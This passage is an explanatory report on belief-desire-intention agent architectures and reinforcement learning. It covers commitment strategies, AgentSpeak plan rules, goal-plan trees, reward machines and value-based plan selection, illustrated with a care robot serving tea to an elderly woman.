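# Reasoning about values and other agents in belief-desire-intention architectures and reinforcement learning

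## What belief-desire-intention agents and reinforcement learners are

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program organised around beliefs about the world, desires (in practice usually goals) and intentions. Intentions are the goals the agent has committed to, together with the plans it is carrying out to achieve them. Programmers write the plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them as it runs. A reinforcement learner instead learns its behaviour by trial and error, from numerical rewards it receives as it acts.

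Both designs describe a single agent acting in its surroundings. Many of the jobs people want agents to do involve other agents, usually humans, and an assistant that doesn't represent what a person thinks, wants or cares about will often help badly. This report covers how far designers can add the ability to represent these things to each design, and how the additions fail. It starts with the basic designs because some additions use an existing part of the design and others need a new one.

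### Intention as commitment

The BDI model began as a theory about people. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire combined with a suitable belief, because it involves commitment. Someone can reasonably want both to go to a party tonight and to stay at home, but it would be a mistake to intend both. A person who intends to go has settled the matter, so they stop continually reconsidering it and start working out how to get there.

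*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to reason. Under decision theory, an agent should take the course of action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the worth of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The longer an agent takes to compute this, the more likely it is that the world has changed by the time it finishes.

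The plans an agent has already adopted reduce the amount of deliberation it has to do. They give it a specific problem to solve. An agent that intends to read a certain book today has to work out whether to borrow it or buy it, and can ignore most of the other things it might do today. The agent also drops any option that clashes with its existing plans before comparing it with the alternatives. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility" in *The Stability of Intentions*. The filter saves effort only if checking for a clash takes much less effort than full deliberation.

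A filter with no exceptions would make an agent very stubborn, so Bratman and his co-authors add an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option anyway. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot on its way to replace the tube in a faulty display. When Rosie arrives and finds that someone has turned the contrast off, the override triggers. Turning a knob is so much easier than fitting a new tube that reconsidering is worthwhile. In another scenario, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie correctly concludes that repair is slightly better, but the improvement is too small to justify the time spent thinking about it. No setting of the override avoids every such mistake, because a robot that reconsiders less often wastes less thought but misses more opportunities.

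Some experimental evidence supports the idea that commitment helps an agent. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), Michael Georgeff, who built some of the first BDI systems, describes a simulated robot collecting points on a grid, where the points appeared, disappeared and changed in value while it planned. When the grid changed slowly, even a program that never replanned did better than one that replanned at every change, but it quickly fell behind when the grid changed fast. Georgeff concludes that an agent should commit to a plan and reconsider it at crucial moments. The experiment covers only one artificial world, and the right amount of reconsidering presumably depends on how fast the world changes and how much computation planning takes.

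### The interpreter cycle

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, reduced the architecture to a loop. An interpreter (the part of the program that runs the agent) reads a queue of events and keeps the stores of beliefs, desires and intentions up to date. Take a household robot that looks after an elderly woman, Ana, who has just asked for tea. Its plan library holds two recipes for tea, one using the kettle and one using hot water from a flask. Each plan carries a trigger and a condition for when it applies. One pass through the loop goes like this:

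1. **Generate options.** The interpreter takes Ana's request from the queue and looks for plans that match it. According to the robot's beliefs the kettle is on its base and the flask is full, so both plans are options.
2. **Deliberate.** The interpreter selects which options to adopt. It picks the kettle.
3. **Update intentions.** The kettle plan joins the intention structure. As the robot works through the plan, its subgoals (get to the kitchen, boil water) stack up on top of it.
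4. **Act.** The robot performs one basic action, such as driving through the kitchen door.
5. **Take in events.** The camera reports an empty base where the kettle should be. That report goes into the queue, and the robot's beliefs change to match.
6. **Drop finished and impossible attitudes.** Had Ana received her tea, the robot would now delete the goal. As it is, the robot deletes the intention to boil the kettle, which it can no longer carry out. The goal of bringing tea survives, and on a later pass the robot reaches for the flask.

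The designer chooses how readily the robot drops an intention in step 6, and Rao and Georgeff distinguish several kinds of commitment. A blindly committed robot rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, so it would keep looking for the kettle. A single-minded robot gives up once it believes that making the tea is impossible. An open-minded robot also gives up when its desires change, for instance because Ana has cancelled her request and the program has removed the goal. OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport when Rao and Georgeff wrote, used single-minded commitment. Its scheduling agent kept to a landing order until it believed either that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its time. The agent did not recalculate when the wind shifted if every aircraft could still land as planned.

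The pure form of this loop is an idealisation. Rao and Georgeff point out that the logic behind it requires proofs that no procedure is guaranteed to complete, so their working systems use a reduced version in which beliefs are simple facts about the present, with no "or" or "if". A robot built that way can store "Ana is in the garden" but not "Ana is in the garden or asleep", even though a statement of the second kind is often the most that anyone knows about another person.

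### What the architecture supplies and what it leaves open

Georgeff says that a belief or goal in these programs can be the value of a variable or a row in a database, so the words "belief" and "desire" may suggest more psychology than the programs contain. The benefits come from keeping such records, even simple ones.

One benefit is that the robot chooses its plan when the need arises, based on its beliefs at that time. Programmers can add a third way of making tea without changing the other two. Rao and Georgeff report that after a team replaced FORTRAN rules with plans in an air-combat simulator, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. The figure comes from the people who built the system, but the reduction would still be large even if they overstated it considerably.

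A BDI agent can recover from a failed plan because it keeps the goal that the plan was meant to achieve. An ordinary subroutine has no record of why it is running, so it can recover only from failures that a programmer foresaw. Georgeff compares the agent to a traveller who misses a train but still arrives because they remember the destination. According to *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, the interpreter in many BDI languages automatically tries another applicable plan for the same goal and, if none works, returns to the larger goal and looks for a different way to achieve it.

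The same records let people inspect the agent's reasons. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987) built a mobile robot this way and stressed, in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, that a program can manipulate and reason about attitudes it represents explicitly. Someone who wants to know why the tea robot is in the kitchen can look up its plan and the goal it serves. This matters for reasoning about other agents, because the vocabulary that describes the robot's own beliefs and goals may also describe Ana's.

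The basic belief-desire-intention model has well-known gaps. In the late 1990s, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues raised two of them with a panel of researchers. The model seemed unsuited to systems that must learn, and its architecture made no provision for other agents. If the kettle is missing every Tuesday, the tea robot will still drive to the empty base every Tuesday. The robot can have beliefs about Ana, but only in the way it has beliefs about the teapot, because the interpreter has no step for predicting what she is likely to do next.

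Martha Pollack, one of the panellists, thought the complaint was misdirected. Bratman's claim is about how intentions focus reasoning, so she argued that it must be compatible with some account of learning and of social life but need not supply either, and she saw no evidence of incompatibility. That seems right as a defence of Bratman, but a designer still has to find the missing parts somewhere. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) counts dozens of new frameworks a year that attach machine learning to BDI agents.

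The basic interpreter also lacks lookahead. It checks whether a plan applies now but does not simulate where the plan leads. The flask plan applies, so the robot pours out the last of the hot water, which Ana needed for her medicine at six. De Silva and colleagues add that most BDI languages do not help an agent deliberate about whether to adopt a goal, and that many choose between applicable plans arbitrarily or by the order in which the programmer wrote them.

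That habit of choosing by typing order points to the lack of a separate place for values. In de Silva and colleagues' summary of Bratman, a person weighs options in light of what they believe, desire, value and care about. Of these, the software kept only beliefs and desires. Agiollo and Omicini describe desires as covering an agent's goals, preferences and values, which is a fair account of common practice. But when all three are stored together, the architecture doesn't distinguish a task for this afternoon, such as "bring tea", from a standard for judging every task, such as "respect Ana's privacy".

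### The same robot as a learner

A reinforcement learner starts from a different description of the world, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (2020) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r$, transition probabilities $p$ giving the chance of each next state after an action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

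At each step the agent observes the state and acts, then receives a reward, which is a single number. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

One technical reason to discount rewards is that, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, an undiscounted sum could be infinite in a task that never ends. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best possible policy could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

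*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates all this with an office robot that collects drink cans and has to watch its battery. The tea robot can have the same worry. Suppose Ana is waiting and the battery is either high or low. With a high battery, delivering the tea always works and earns 10. With a low battery there are two actions. Delivering at once works 70% of the time and earns 10, but 30% of the time the robot dies in the corridor, which costs 20 and ends the attempt. Recharging costs 1 for the delay and makes the battery high. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the figures for a low battery are:

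- deliver at once: $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$
- recharge, then deliver: $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$

So the best policy is to recharge. The learner does not know any of these figures and has to estimate them from experience. One standard method, Q-learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers among many others, keeps an estimate for each state and action and nudges it after every step:

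$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the state the robot lands in and $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. In this example, every estimate starts at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$. The robot sets off on a low battery and succeeds by luck, so its estimate for that choice rises to 5. The next time, it runs out of power in the corridor and the estimate falls to −7.5. Recharging now has the higher estimate, so the robot recharges and gets a reward of −1 for the delay, which lowers the estimate for recharging to −0.5. It then delivers successfully from a high battery, and the estimate for that delivery rises to 5. The next time it recharges, the update includes the value of that delivery, and the estimate for recharging rises to 1.5. With practice, the recharging estimate approaches 8. The robot also has to try actions with low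 estimates from time to time, or one unlucky result could make it avoid a good action permanently.

Unlike the basic BDI agent, the learner improves with experience and takes account of what comes later, which is already included in the 8 beside "recharge". But it lacks the BDI agent's inspectable reasons, since its table of numbers doesn't record that the purpose of recharging is to get Ana her tea. If Ana switches to coffee, the numbers will still reflect the old task until new rewards correct them.

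A reinforcement learner's purpose is defined entirely by its reward. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. They also warn designers to reward what they want done and not to use the reward to advise the learner on how to do it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

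Ana belongs to the environment, which the chapter defines as everything outside the agent. She affects the robot through the transition probabilities and through any reward the designer has attached to serving her. If the state records only the battery and the request, the robot will wake her to hand over the tea. Adding "Ana is asleep" to the state fixes this, but someone has to think of adding it. By the Markov condition, her opinions should also be in the state because they influence what she does next, but no sensor measures them.

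### Three questions about another agent

In the morning, a robot moves the biscuits from a tin to the cupboard. That evening, Ana opens the tin. What should the robot do?

It depends partly on what Ana believes. If she thinks the biscuits are still in the tin, telling her where they are would help, but if she saw the robot move them, she wants something else. Attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states to another agent, and using them to predict what it will do, is called theory of mind.

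It also depends on what she is trying to do. She may want a biscuit, or she may be checking whether to buy more. Opening the tin is consistent with both goals, so we couldn't tell which one she has even if we knew exactly what she believes about the biscuits.

Ana's choices also depend on her values. She could have called the robot but did not, perhaps because she highly values doing things for herself. If so, fetching the biscuits for her would achieve her goal but still be unwelcome. A goal like hers lasts five minutes, whereas the priority she gives to independence was already there last year and will shape how she handles the stairs and the shopping tomorrow.

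These questions require different evidence, and a robot can get one right and the others wrong. One observation may be enough to guess an agent's goal, but inferring its values takes many observed choices, especially ones where acting on a value means giving something up. Designers may be tempted to merge the questions, particularly in reinforcement learning, where one reward function can represent both a passing wish and a lifelong principle.

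The vocabulary makes the merging easier. Reinforcement learning textbooks call expected return "value" and the Q-function an "action-value function", so in their terms the robot assigns recharging a value of 8. From here on, "value" means only a lasting priority, such as health, fairness or Ana's independence, that an agent uses to compare goals and plans.

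## Choosing a representation for goals and plans

A robot that tracks Ana's goals needs a format for storing them. It would most naturally reuse the format it has for its own goals, so the designer's choice of that format also limits what the robot can later represent about her. BDI languages and reinforcement learning offer several formats, which differ mostly in what the agent can detect about a goal after it starts working on it.

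### Plan rules in AgentSpeak

AgentSpeak is a BDI programming language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996. Jason is an interpreter that runs an extended version of it. An agent's program consists of some initial beliefs and a library of plan rules, each with three parts:

`triggering event : context <- body.`

The triggering event is the addition (`+`) or deletion (`-`) of a belief or a goal. An exclamation mark denotes an achievement goal, which is a state the agent wants to bring about. A question mark denotes a test goal, which is a query to the agent's beliefs. The context is a condition that must follow from those beliefs before the agent may use the plan. The body is a sequence of actions, subgoals and changes to beliefs.

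Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, the interpreter's manual, illustrate this with an agent that goes to concerts. With longer variable names, one of their rules is:

`+concert(Artist, Venue) : likes(Artist) <- !book_tickets(Artist, Venue).`

Suppose the agent sees a listing and adds the belief `concert(quartet, town_hall)`. The addition is an event, and on the next cycle the interpreter looks for rules whose trigger matches it. This rule matches, with `quartet` as the artist and `town_hall` as the venue, so it is a relevant plan. The interpreter then checks the context, which holds because the agent likes the quartet. The plan is therefore applicable, and the interpreter starts a new intention containing it.

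The plan's only step is a subgoal, so executing it produces a second event, `+!book_tickets(quartet, town_hall)`. The booking plan has this event as its trigger, and its context requires the phone to be free. If the phone is free, the interpreter puts the booking plan on top of the concert plan in the same intention, and the agent makes the call. In each cycle, the interpreter chooses which event to handle, which applicable plan to use and which intention to advance. AgentSpeak leaves open how to make these choices, and Jason lets programmers write their own functions for them.

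The agent's taste in music appears only as a belief that the plan's context condition checks. The check either allows the plan or rules it out, so the agent can't weigh a mild liking for the music against the price of an expensive ticket.

If the phone is busy and no other booking plan applies, the goal fails. Goals also fail when an action fails or when a test goal finds no matching belief. Jason then posts a goal-deletion event, as Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge explain in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, and programmers can write a rule for that event too. The rule is mainly used for cleaning up, because a robot that has poured half a cup of tea can't undo this by backtracking, as an ordinary logic program would, and needs further actions to put things right. The rule `-!g : true <- !g.` makes the agent try goal `g` again after every failure. Without a rule for the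 deletion event, the agent normally drops the whole intention.

### When the plan succeeds but the goal does not

In the concert program, the goal of booking tickets exists only as the event that triggers a plan. When the last step of the plan has run, the goal disappears, and the agent never checks whether it has any tickets.

Hübner and his co-authors show the problem with a robot that has to reach a location. In slightly clearer notation, its plan is:

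`+!at(X,Y) : battery(B) & B > 0.2 <- go(X,Y).`

If a wheel slips on a rug, `go` may finish without reporting an error while the robot is still in the hall. The interpreter then removes the goal as if the robot had arrived. Adding the test `?at(X,Y)` to the end of the plan body prevents this, because the test fails unless the robot believes it is in the right place. The goal is now declarative, meaning that it describes a state of the world and not just a procedure to run. The full pattern adds two more rules. One lets the goal succeed immediately if the robot is already there, and the other drops the goal as soon as the robot believes it has arrived, even in the middle of a plan. These checks all depend on the robot's beliefs, so a robot with a faulty position sensor can still pass the test in the wrong room.

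In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues build the same idea into a language called CAN. The goal $\text{Goal}(s, P, f)$ means that the agent should achieve the condition $s$ using the plans $P$, and fail if $f$ becomes true. The agent stops pursuing the goal as soon as $s$ or $f$ holds. If it runs out of plans before then, it tries them again.

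Their example is a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. If someone moves the chair away from the table after the first jump, the plan fails but the goal remains, so the cat finds another route via a shelf. If there is food on the shelf, the cat has reached its goal early and abandons the rest of the plan. If someone moves the food instead of the chair, the cat completes its original plan but lands on an empty table. It would stop there if it had only an event goal, but with a declarative goal it would keep looking for food.

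Hübner and colleagues consider special syntax for declarative goals unnecessary, since a few standard AgentSpeak rules can express them. Winikoff and colleagues want goals to be explicit objects because an agent with a record of its goals can also compare them. The rules seem sufficient for an agent that pursues one goal at a time, but an agent needs the record to notice that making Ana's tea will interfere with her medicine.

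The goals discussed so far have all been achievement goals, which end when their condition becomes true. A maintenance goal, such as keeping the battery above 20%, is usually satisfied at the start, so an agent that drops satisfied goals would delete it immediately. The agent has to keep the goal while its condition holds and act when the condition fails or is about to fail. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) covers both types in one account of how agents manage goals. Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) propose a definition that unifies the common goal types.

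A simple version of maintenance uses a rule that adds a goal when the agent holds a certain belief. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, give the example of an idle cleaning robot that adopts the goal of a clean room whenever it believes that the room is dirty. This works well for dirt but less well for keeping the hallway clear so that Ana doesn't trip, because the robot needs to act before anything has gone wrong.

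### Defining commitment exactly

An agent with persistent goals also needs a rule for giving them up. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) used a logic of possible worlds to precisely define the blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment described earlier.

Each possible world in this logic is a tree of moments with one past and many futures, and the branches are the choices open to the agent. An agent that lacks information has several belief worlds. If the robot doesn't know whether Ana is asleep, she is asleep in one of its belief worlds and awake in another. The robot believes a statement if it is true in all of its belief worlds. An agent also has goal worlds, which contain only the futures it wants, and intention worlds, which contain only those it has committed to attempting.

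The definitions use four symbols. $A$ means "on every future path", $E$ means "on at least one", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $U$ means "until". Blind commitment to $\phi$ is then:

$$\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond\phi) \supset A\,(\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond\phi)\ U\ \text{BEL}(\phi))$$

In words, if the agent intends that $\phi$ will inevitably come about, it keeps this intention until it believes $\phi$. The other strategies change only the part after "until":

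| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until it | Condition after $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | believes it has succeeded | $\text{BEL}(\phi)$ |
| Single-minded | believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | $\text{BEL}(\phi) \lor \neg\text{BEL}(E\Diamond\phi)$ |
| Open-minded | believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | $\text{BEL}(\phi) \lor \neg\text{GOAL}(E\Diamond\phi)$ |

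An open-minded agent also gives up on impossible goals, because a separate axiom limits an agent's goals to those it believes it could achieve. Rao and Georgeff suggest mixing the strategies by being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. This would suit the tea robot, which would stop if Ana cancelled her request but wouldn't keep reconsidering whether to use the kettle or the flask while she still wanted tea.

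The logic leads to some odd results. Rao and Georgeff add an axiom against putting things off forever, which says that an agent eventually gives up every intention. A blindly committed agent therefore always ends up believing that it has succeeded, though that belief may be false. The proof holds even if the agent never acts on its intentions, and Rao and Georgeff admit that the theorem is less useful than one would like. If the axiom applied to maintenance goals, the robot would eventually stop looking after its battery, but they note that restricting the axiom to actions avoids this.

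The logic lets an agent intend an action without intending the side effects it expects. A patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that fillings always hurt, without intending the pain. Similarly, the robot can intend to boil the kettle, and believe that the noise will wake Ana, without intending to wake her. That seems right as an account of intention, but the logic gives the robot no reason to avoid waking her.

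Running the logic directly as a program isn't practical. An agent that followed it would have to believe every logically valid statement, a problem known as logical omniscience. Proofs in the logic may also never finish, so Rao and Georgeff recommend theorem provers only for checking a design offline. Their running systems use an ordinary stack of plans instead of the intention worlds.

An agent's commitment therefore depends on details of the interpreter, which can make it give up a goal too soon or pursue it too long. Sardina and Padgham describe a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda, but the shop has only water left. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst, while a CAN agent may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. Their own language, CANPLAN2, lets the agent drop a stuck subgoal if it has another way to achieve the larger goal, so the agent buys the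 water. They prove that a CANPLAN2 agent that starts with no achieved or failed declarative goals never carries such goals from one cycle to the next, whatever happens around it. They acknowledge, however, that the agent may keep trying a plan for buying soda that always applies but never works.

### Goal-plan trees and the choice of what to do next

To choose water over soda, the agent has to know that the soda was for quenching its thirst. A goal-plan tree lays out all such relations. Here is one for Ana's tea:

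- Goal: Ana has tea
  - Plan: use the kettle
    - Goal: the water is boiling
    - Action: pour the water into the cup
    - Goal: the cup is with Ana
  - Plan: use the flask
    - Action: pour the flask into the cup
    - Goal: the cup is with Ana

Goals are "or" nodes, because any one plan below a goal is enough to achieve it. Plans are ordered "and" nodes, because the agent has to complete every step, from top to bottom. Each subgoal has its own plans below it, which this tree leaves out. If the robot can either carry the cup to Ana or call her to the kitchen, and has one way to boil water, the full tree contains four ways of getting her tea. *Progressing Intention Progression* (Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2017) states that a program can compute these trees in advance from the agent's plan library. The nodes can also carry information such as costs, deadlines or (as the next section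 describes) effects on values.

Winikoff and colleagues use this structure to check goals for conflicts. They work out which subgoals are necessary, meaning that they occur whichever plan the agent picks, and which are merely possible. For a goal $g$ with alternative plans $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$N(g) = \{g\} \cup \bigcap_i N(p_i) \qquad\qquad M(g) = \{g\} \cup \bigcup_i M(p_i)$$

Here $N$ is the set of necessary subgoals and $M$ is the set of possible ones. For a plan, each set is the union of the corresponding sets for its steps. Getting the cup to Ana is a necessary subgoal of the tea goal, while boiling water is only a possible one. Two goals certainly conflict if a necessary subgoal of one clashes with a necessary subgoal of the other. They are certainly compatible if none of their possible subgoals clash. Otherwise, whether they conflict depends on which plans the agent chooses.

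Resources need a separate check because their use adds up. Suppose the robot has 50 units of energy. One goal needs 20, and another has two subgoals that need 25 each. Comparing the first goal with each subgoal separately reveals no conflict, because each pair needs only 45 units, but the two goals together need 70. The same check applies to hot water. If Ana's medicine requires the water left in the flask, an agent that compares the plans will make tea with the kettle, which avoids the conflict.

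When an agent has several goals under way, it keeps a tree for each, with a pointer to the current step. On every cycle it must decide which pointer to advance and, if the next step is a subgoal, which plan to use for it. Logan and colleagues call this the intention progression problem. A solution is a policy that picks the next step to maximise some overall utility. Trying every order quickly becomes impractical, since two intentions of five steps each can be interleaved in 252 ways and three in 756,756, even before counting alternative plans.

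The order in which an agent carries out the steps of its intentions often matters. Dann, Yao and colleagues describe an agent that has to craft a stick and a plank in different places in *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*. Both need wood, so the agent can save time by collecting enough for both before making either. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* describes a Mars rover with enough charge to reach one of two sites but not to travel between them. It can visit both only if it recharges first. An agent that alternates between its intentions one step at a time can't recognize the chance to save time or the need to recharge.

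Logan and colleagues reported in 2017 that BDI languages typically scheduled intentions by taking turns, unless a programmer wrote a better scheduler by hand. Some alternative schedulers summarise the needs and effects of each goal-plan tree and use the summaries to avoid clashes. Others first advance the intentions most at risk of having no applicable plan later. A third group uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which the agent simulates many random continuations of each possible next step and spends more simulations on the steps that have turned out well. Dann and colleagues extend this method to scheduling around other agents.

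All these methods need a measure of the best outcome. Logan and colleagues mention the number of goals achieved, fairness between goals, priorities and deadlines, and leave the choice open. If the robot can't manage both Ana's tea and her medicine, the scheduler will drop whichever ranks lower on the designer's measure.

### The same tasks for a reinforcement learner

For a reinforcement learner, the designer states the goal through the reward and writes no plans. In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) use a simple reward of 1 for an action that leads directly to the goal and 0 for any other action. The designer can express a maintenance goal as a small penalty at every step on which the condition to be maintained is false.

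A reward of this kind has the main advantage of a declarative goal. If the robot is rewarded when Ana takes the cup, it gets nothing for driving to her empty chair. But if the designer rewards it for setting a cup down beside the chair, it gets the reward even when Ana isn't there.

The learner looks up an action in its policy at every step and makes no commitments in Bratman's sense. Reconsidering takes almost no computation while it runs, because the heavy computation was done when the policy was trained.

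A policy trained for one fixed reward has to be retrained when Ana switches from tea to coffee. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes the goal as an extra input and gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. After training it on many goals, the designer can switch requests by changing only $g$. The designer can also train a separate Q-function for each goal, as Dann and colleagues do.

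Combinations of goals are harder to handle because 20 possible goals form over a million sets, and Dann and colleagues rule out training a Q-function for each set. To predict an agent with several goals, they assume that it pursues the goal with the highest Q-value until the Q-values for that goal fall below a threshold, which indicates that the agent has either achieved the goal or can no longer achieve it. The agent then switches to another goal. This is essentially single-minded commitment, which they had to add because the Q-functions don't provide it.

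Some tasks depend on what has already happened. Suppose Ana has to take a pill, but only after breakfast. When the robot stands empty-handed in the kitchen, its sensor readings are the same whether or not she has eaten. A reward based only on those current readings would therefore be the same in both situations.

A reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (2020) describes in detail, adds the missing memory. It is a small finite-state machine that moves between stages when certain events happen and gives out a reward with each move. For the pill it could look like this:

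| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: Ana has not eaten | Ana eats breakfast | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$: Ana has not eaten | Ana takes the pill | end | −1 |
| $u_1$: Ana has eaten | Ana takes the pill | end | 1 |

The learner bases its actions on the pair $(s, u)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $u$ is the stage of the machine. The pair contains everything about the past that matters for the reward, so standard methods such as Q-learning work again.

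The machine can also speed up learning, because the learner can use it to work out what reward the same experience would have produced at another stage. If the robot brings the pill too early, it receives −1, but the same trip would have produced a reward of 1 at stage $u_1$. The learner can therefore update its estimates for both stages from that one trip.

With a reward machine, as with a plan, a person can see which stage the robot has reached. But a reward machine contains no instructions for making breakfast, so the robot still has to learn how. It also needs a reliable detector for each event. If the robot mistakes an untouched plate for a finished breakfast, the reward machine moves to the wrong stage and the robot earns its reward for giving Ana the pill on an empty stomach.

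### Translating between plans and policies

Simari and Parsons ask whether plans and policies are really alternatives. They compare a BDI agent and an MDP agent in the same world, with the same states, actions and transition probabilities. They set desires and rewards aside, because these matter only as steps towards intentions and policies. They then relate the MDP agent's policy to the BDI agent's plan, which they treat as a fixed sequence of actions leading to an intended state.

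An agent can turn a policy into a plan by following the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until it reaches a state that is better than those around it. That state becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it become the plan. The earlier policy for the tea robot was to recharge when the battery is low and deliver when it is high. Starting from a low battery, this gives the plan "recharge, then deliver".

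The translation loses the contingencies. Suppose someone has unplugged the charging dock, so the robot's battery is still low after it tries to recharge. The policy covers this case, so a robot following it tries again. The plan's next step is to deliver, which in the earlier example carried a 30% chance of running out of power in the corridor, so a BDI agent has to notice that the recharge failed and choose a new plan.

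Simari and Parsons argue that if a BDI agent always selects the intention and the plan with the highest expected utility, its plans will agree with the optimal policy, provided that it breaks ties in the same way as the policy. They extend the result to unreliable actions and to worlds the agent can only partly observe. So a BDI agent can in principle act optimally, but always selecting the best intention and plan is very demanding, because the agent normally picks its intention before it has worked out what achieving it will require.

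Simari and Parsons turn a plan into a policy by giving each step on the path a value, which is its number (1 for the first step, 2 for the second and so on) multiplied by the utility of the plan. Everything off the path gets 0. The value iteration algorithm then spreads these values to neighbouring states, so the policy gradually covers more of the world. If the robot strays before the algorithm has finished, it takes the shortest way back to the path, even if another route to the goal would be better.

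They also describe these numbers as a reward function, but using them as ordinary rewards can keep a reinforcement learner from finishing the task. Take a two-step path with rewards of 1 and 2, where the task ends at the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$. Going straight there earns $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. If the robot can step back for a reward of 0 and repeat the first step, doing so forever earns $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots \approx 5.3$, so the learner would never finish. The numbers work as intended only if they are used as fixed values that point along the path.

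This direction loses the agent's reasons. The resulting policy reflects one set of intentions and may become invalid when the agent changes its mind. Covering every intention the agent might adopt would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly, as Simari and Parsons acknowledge. The numbers also describe the route, not its purpose. Anyone who took them for the robot's preferences would wrongly conclude that it values being in the corridor, especially near Ana's door.

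Simari and Parsons's later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, compares the two approaches on TileWorld, a simulated grid that changes while the agent acts. The MDP agent did consistently better in small worlds, but not in worlds too large for an exact solution. This supports the original case for BDI agents, that full optimisation takes too long. However, the comparison predates the widespread use of learners based on large neural networks. These can find good policies without an exact solution, so the size of the world alone is now a weaker reason to choose a BDI agent.

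### Which format suits which job

An event goal is enough when the robot only has to carry out a procedure, such as sounding an alarm. In a house with other people, most goals should probably be declarative, because anyone can undo the robot's work or do it first. The designer then has to write success and failure conditions and give the robot sensors to check them. Goal-plan trees become worthwhile when several goals need the same limited time or hot water, provided that someone can write the plans.

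Rewards suit tasks where success is easy to recognise but the procedure is hard to write down, such as gripping a wet cup, and where repeated failure during training is acceptable. Goal-conditioned policies suit a large family of similar requests, and reward machines suit tasks in which the order of events matters. A designer can also combine the formats by putting learned skills at the bottom of a hand-written plan tree.

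When the goals belong to Ana, the robot can use a plan tree to predict her next step. If she has filled the kettle, she will probably want a cup soon. But the tree contains only the ways of making tea that a programmer thought of, and Ana may make it differently. With a set of Q-functions, the robot isn't limited to particular recipes, but it must assume that Ana is acting roughly efficiently to reach one of the goals on the designer's list.

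## Adding values to plan selection in BDI agents

A goal-plan tree lists the ways the robot could make Ana's tea but doesn't record which one she would want it to use. To choose by her values, the robot needs to know how each plan affects the things she cares about and how much she cares about each.

### Why a plan order or a score is not enough

Padgham and Singh (2013), in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, describe a travel agent program with one plan for flying and one for taking the train. Flying is usually better, so the programmer lists it first. But the train is better for trips under 500 km, and a fixed order can't express that. Programmers often get around this by adding "the distance is over 500 km" to the context condition of the flying plan. The agent then takes the train on short trips, but it can't fall back on a flight if the train is full, because the new condition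 rules flying out.

Padgham and Singh instead give each plan a default score and further scores for particular situations. Flying scores 5 by default, 7 with an airline rated above four stars and −10 during a volcanic ash warning. The train scores 3 by default and 8 for distances under 500 km. When several conditions hold at once, a function chosen by the programmer combines their scores, and the choice of function can change which plan the agent selects. Suppose the trip is over 500 km, the airline has five stars and there is an ash warning. If the function takes the highest score, flying gets 7 and the agent books the flight. If it adds the scores, flying gets −3 and the agent takes the train.

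These scores fix the problem with plan order, but they leave out the reasons behind them. The 7 presumably reflects comfort, and the −10 danger and delays. If Ana becomes more cautious, the program has no safety setting for her to raise. A programmer would have to find and rescore every plan that involves a risk, including the ones about stairs and kettles. Padgham and Singh use scores to express which plan a designer considers better in general, and they set aside the preferences of individual users.

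A value applies to otherwise unrelated decisions. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, give the example of someone who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on their birthday. Enjoyment outweighs health when they decide whether to have cake, but health still matters when they decide how to get to the shop, so they walk. A score attached to the cake plan would not affect the choice between walking and driving.

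### Arguing about what to do

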